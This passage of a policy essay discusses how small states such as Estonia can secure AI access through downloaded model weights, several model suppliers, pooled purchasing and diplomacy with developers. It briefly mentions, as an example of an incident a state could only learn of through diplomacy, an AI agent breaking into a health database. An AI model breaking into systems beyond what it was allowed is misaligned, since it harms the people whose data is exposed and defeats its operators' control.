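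Downloaded weights are different because the state already has the files. Estonia could store them in Luxembourg alongside its registers and run them there if it had enough chips on site. Backups alone may justify the cost for an island state that worries more about storms than export controls.

### What strengthens diplomacy and what replaces it

A tested fallback strengthens a state in talks with a developer, because the state can credibly walk away. *Access, not ownership, key to AI sovereignty outside US* (Ito, 2026) calls the use of several models a form of deterrence, since cutting off one of them then achieves little. Ito co-founded Sakana AI, a Japanese company, and so has an interest in the question, but the argument holds as long as no single government can cut off all the models at once.

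Shared testing also strengthens diplomacy, because it gives developers something they want. Pooled purchasing can get better terms, but the members then share a negotiator, who may drop a request that matters to only one of them, such as better performance in Icelandic.

For routine office work, a small state can avoid most dealings with developers by using a downloaded model. A ministry that drafts letters with a model on its own machines has no need to negotiate prices with a developer. Patching software well can also provide some of the protection that early access to a security model would offer.

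None of these measures replaces talks about restricted models or incidents. The Estonian government could not learn from a copy of Kimi in Tallinn that an OpenAI agent had broken into a health database. The United Kingdom has invested in computers, testing, a national model and talent, yet its users lost access to Fable in June like everyone else. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the remaining risk for such a state is "chiefly diplomatic rather than technical".

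Some critics see the diplomacy itself as the risk. In *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, Caffarra (2026) argues that tying European industry to American frontier laboratories will deepen Europe's dependence, and dismisses offering permits, subsidies and tax breaks in exchange for access. This objection is strong against a small state that commits its electricity or industrial data for many years, but it hardly applies to one that asks a developer for an emergency contact and keeps a second model running.
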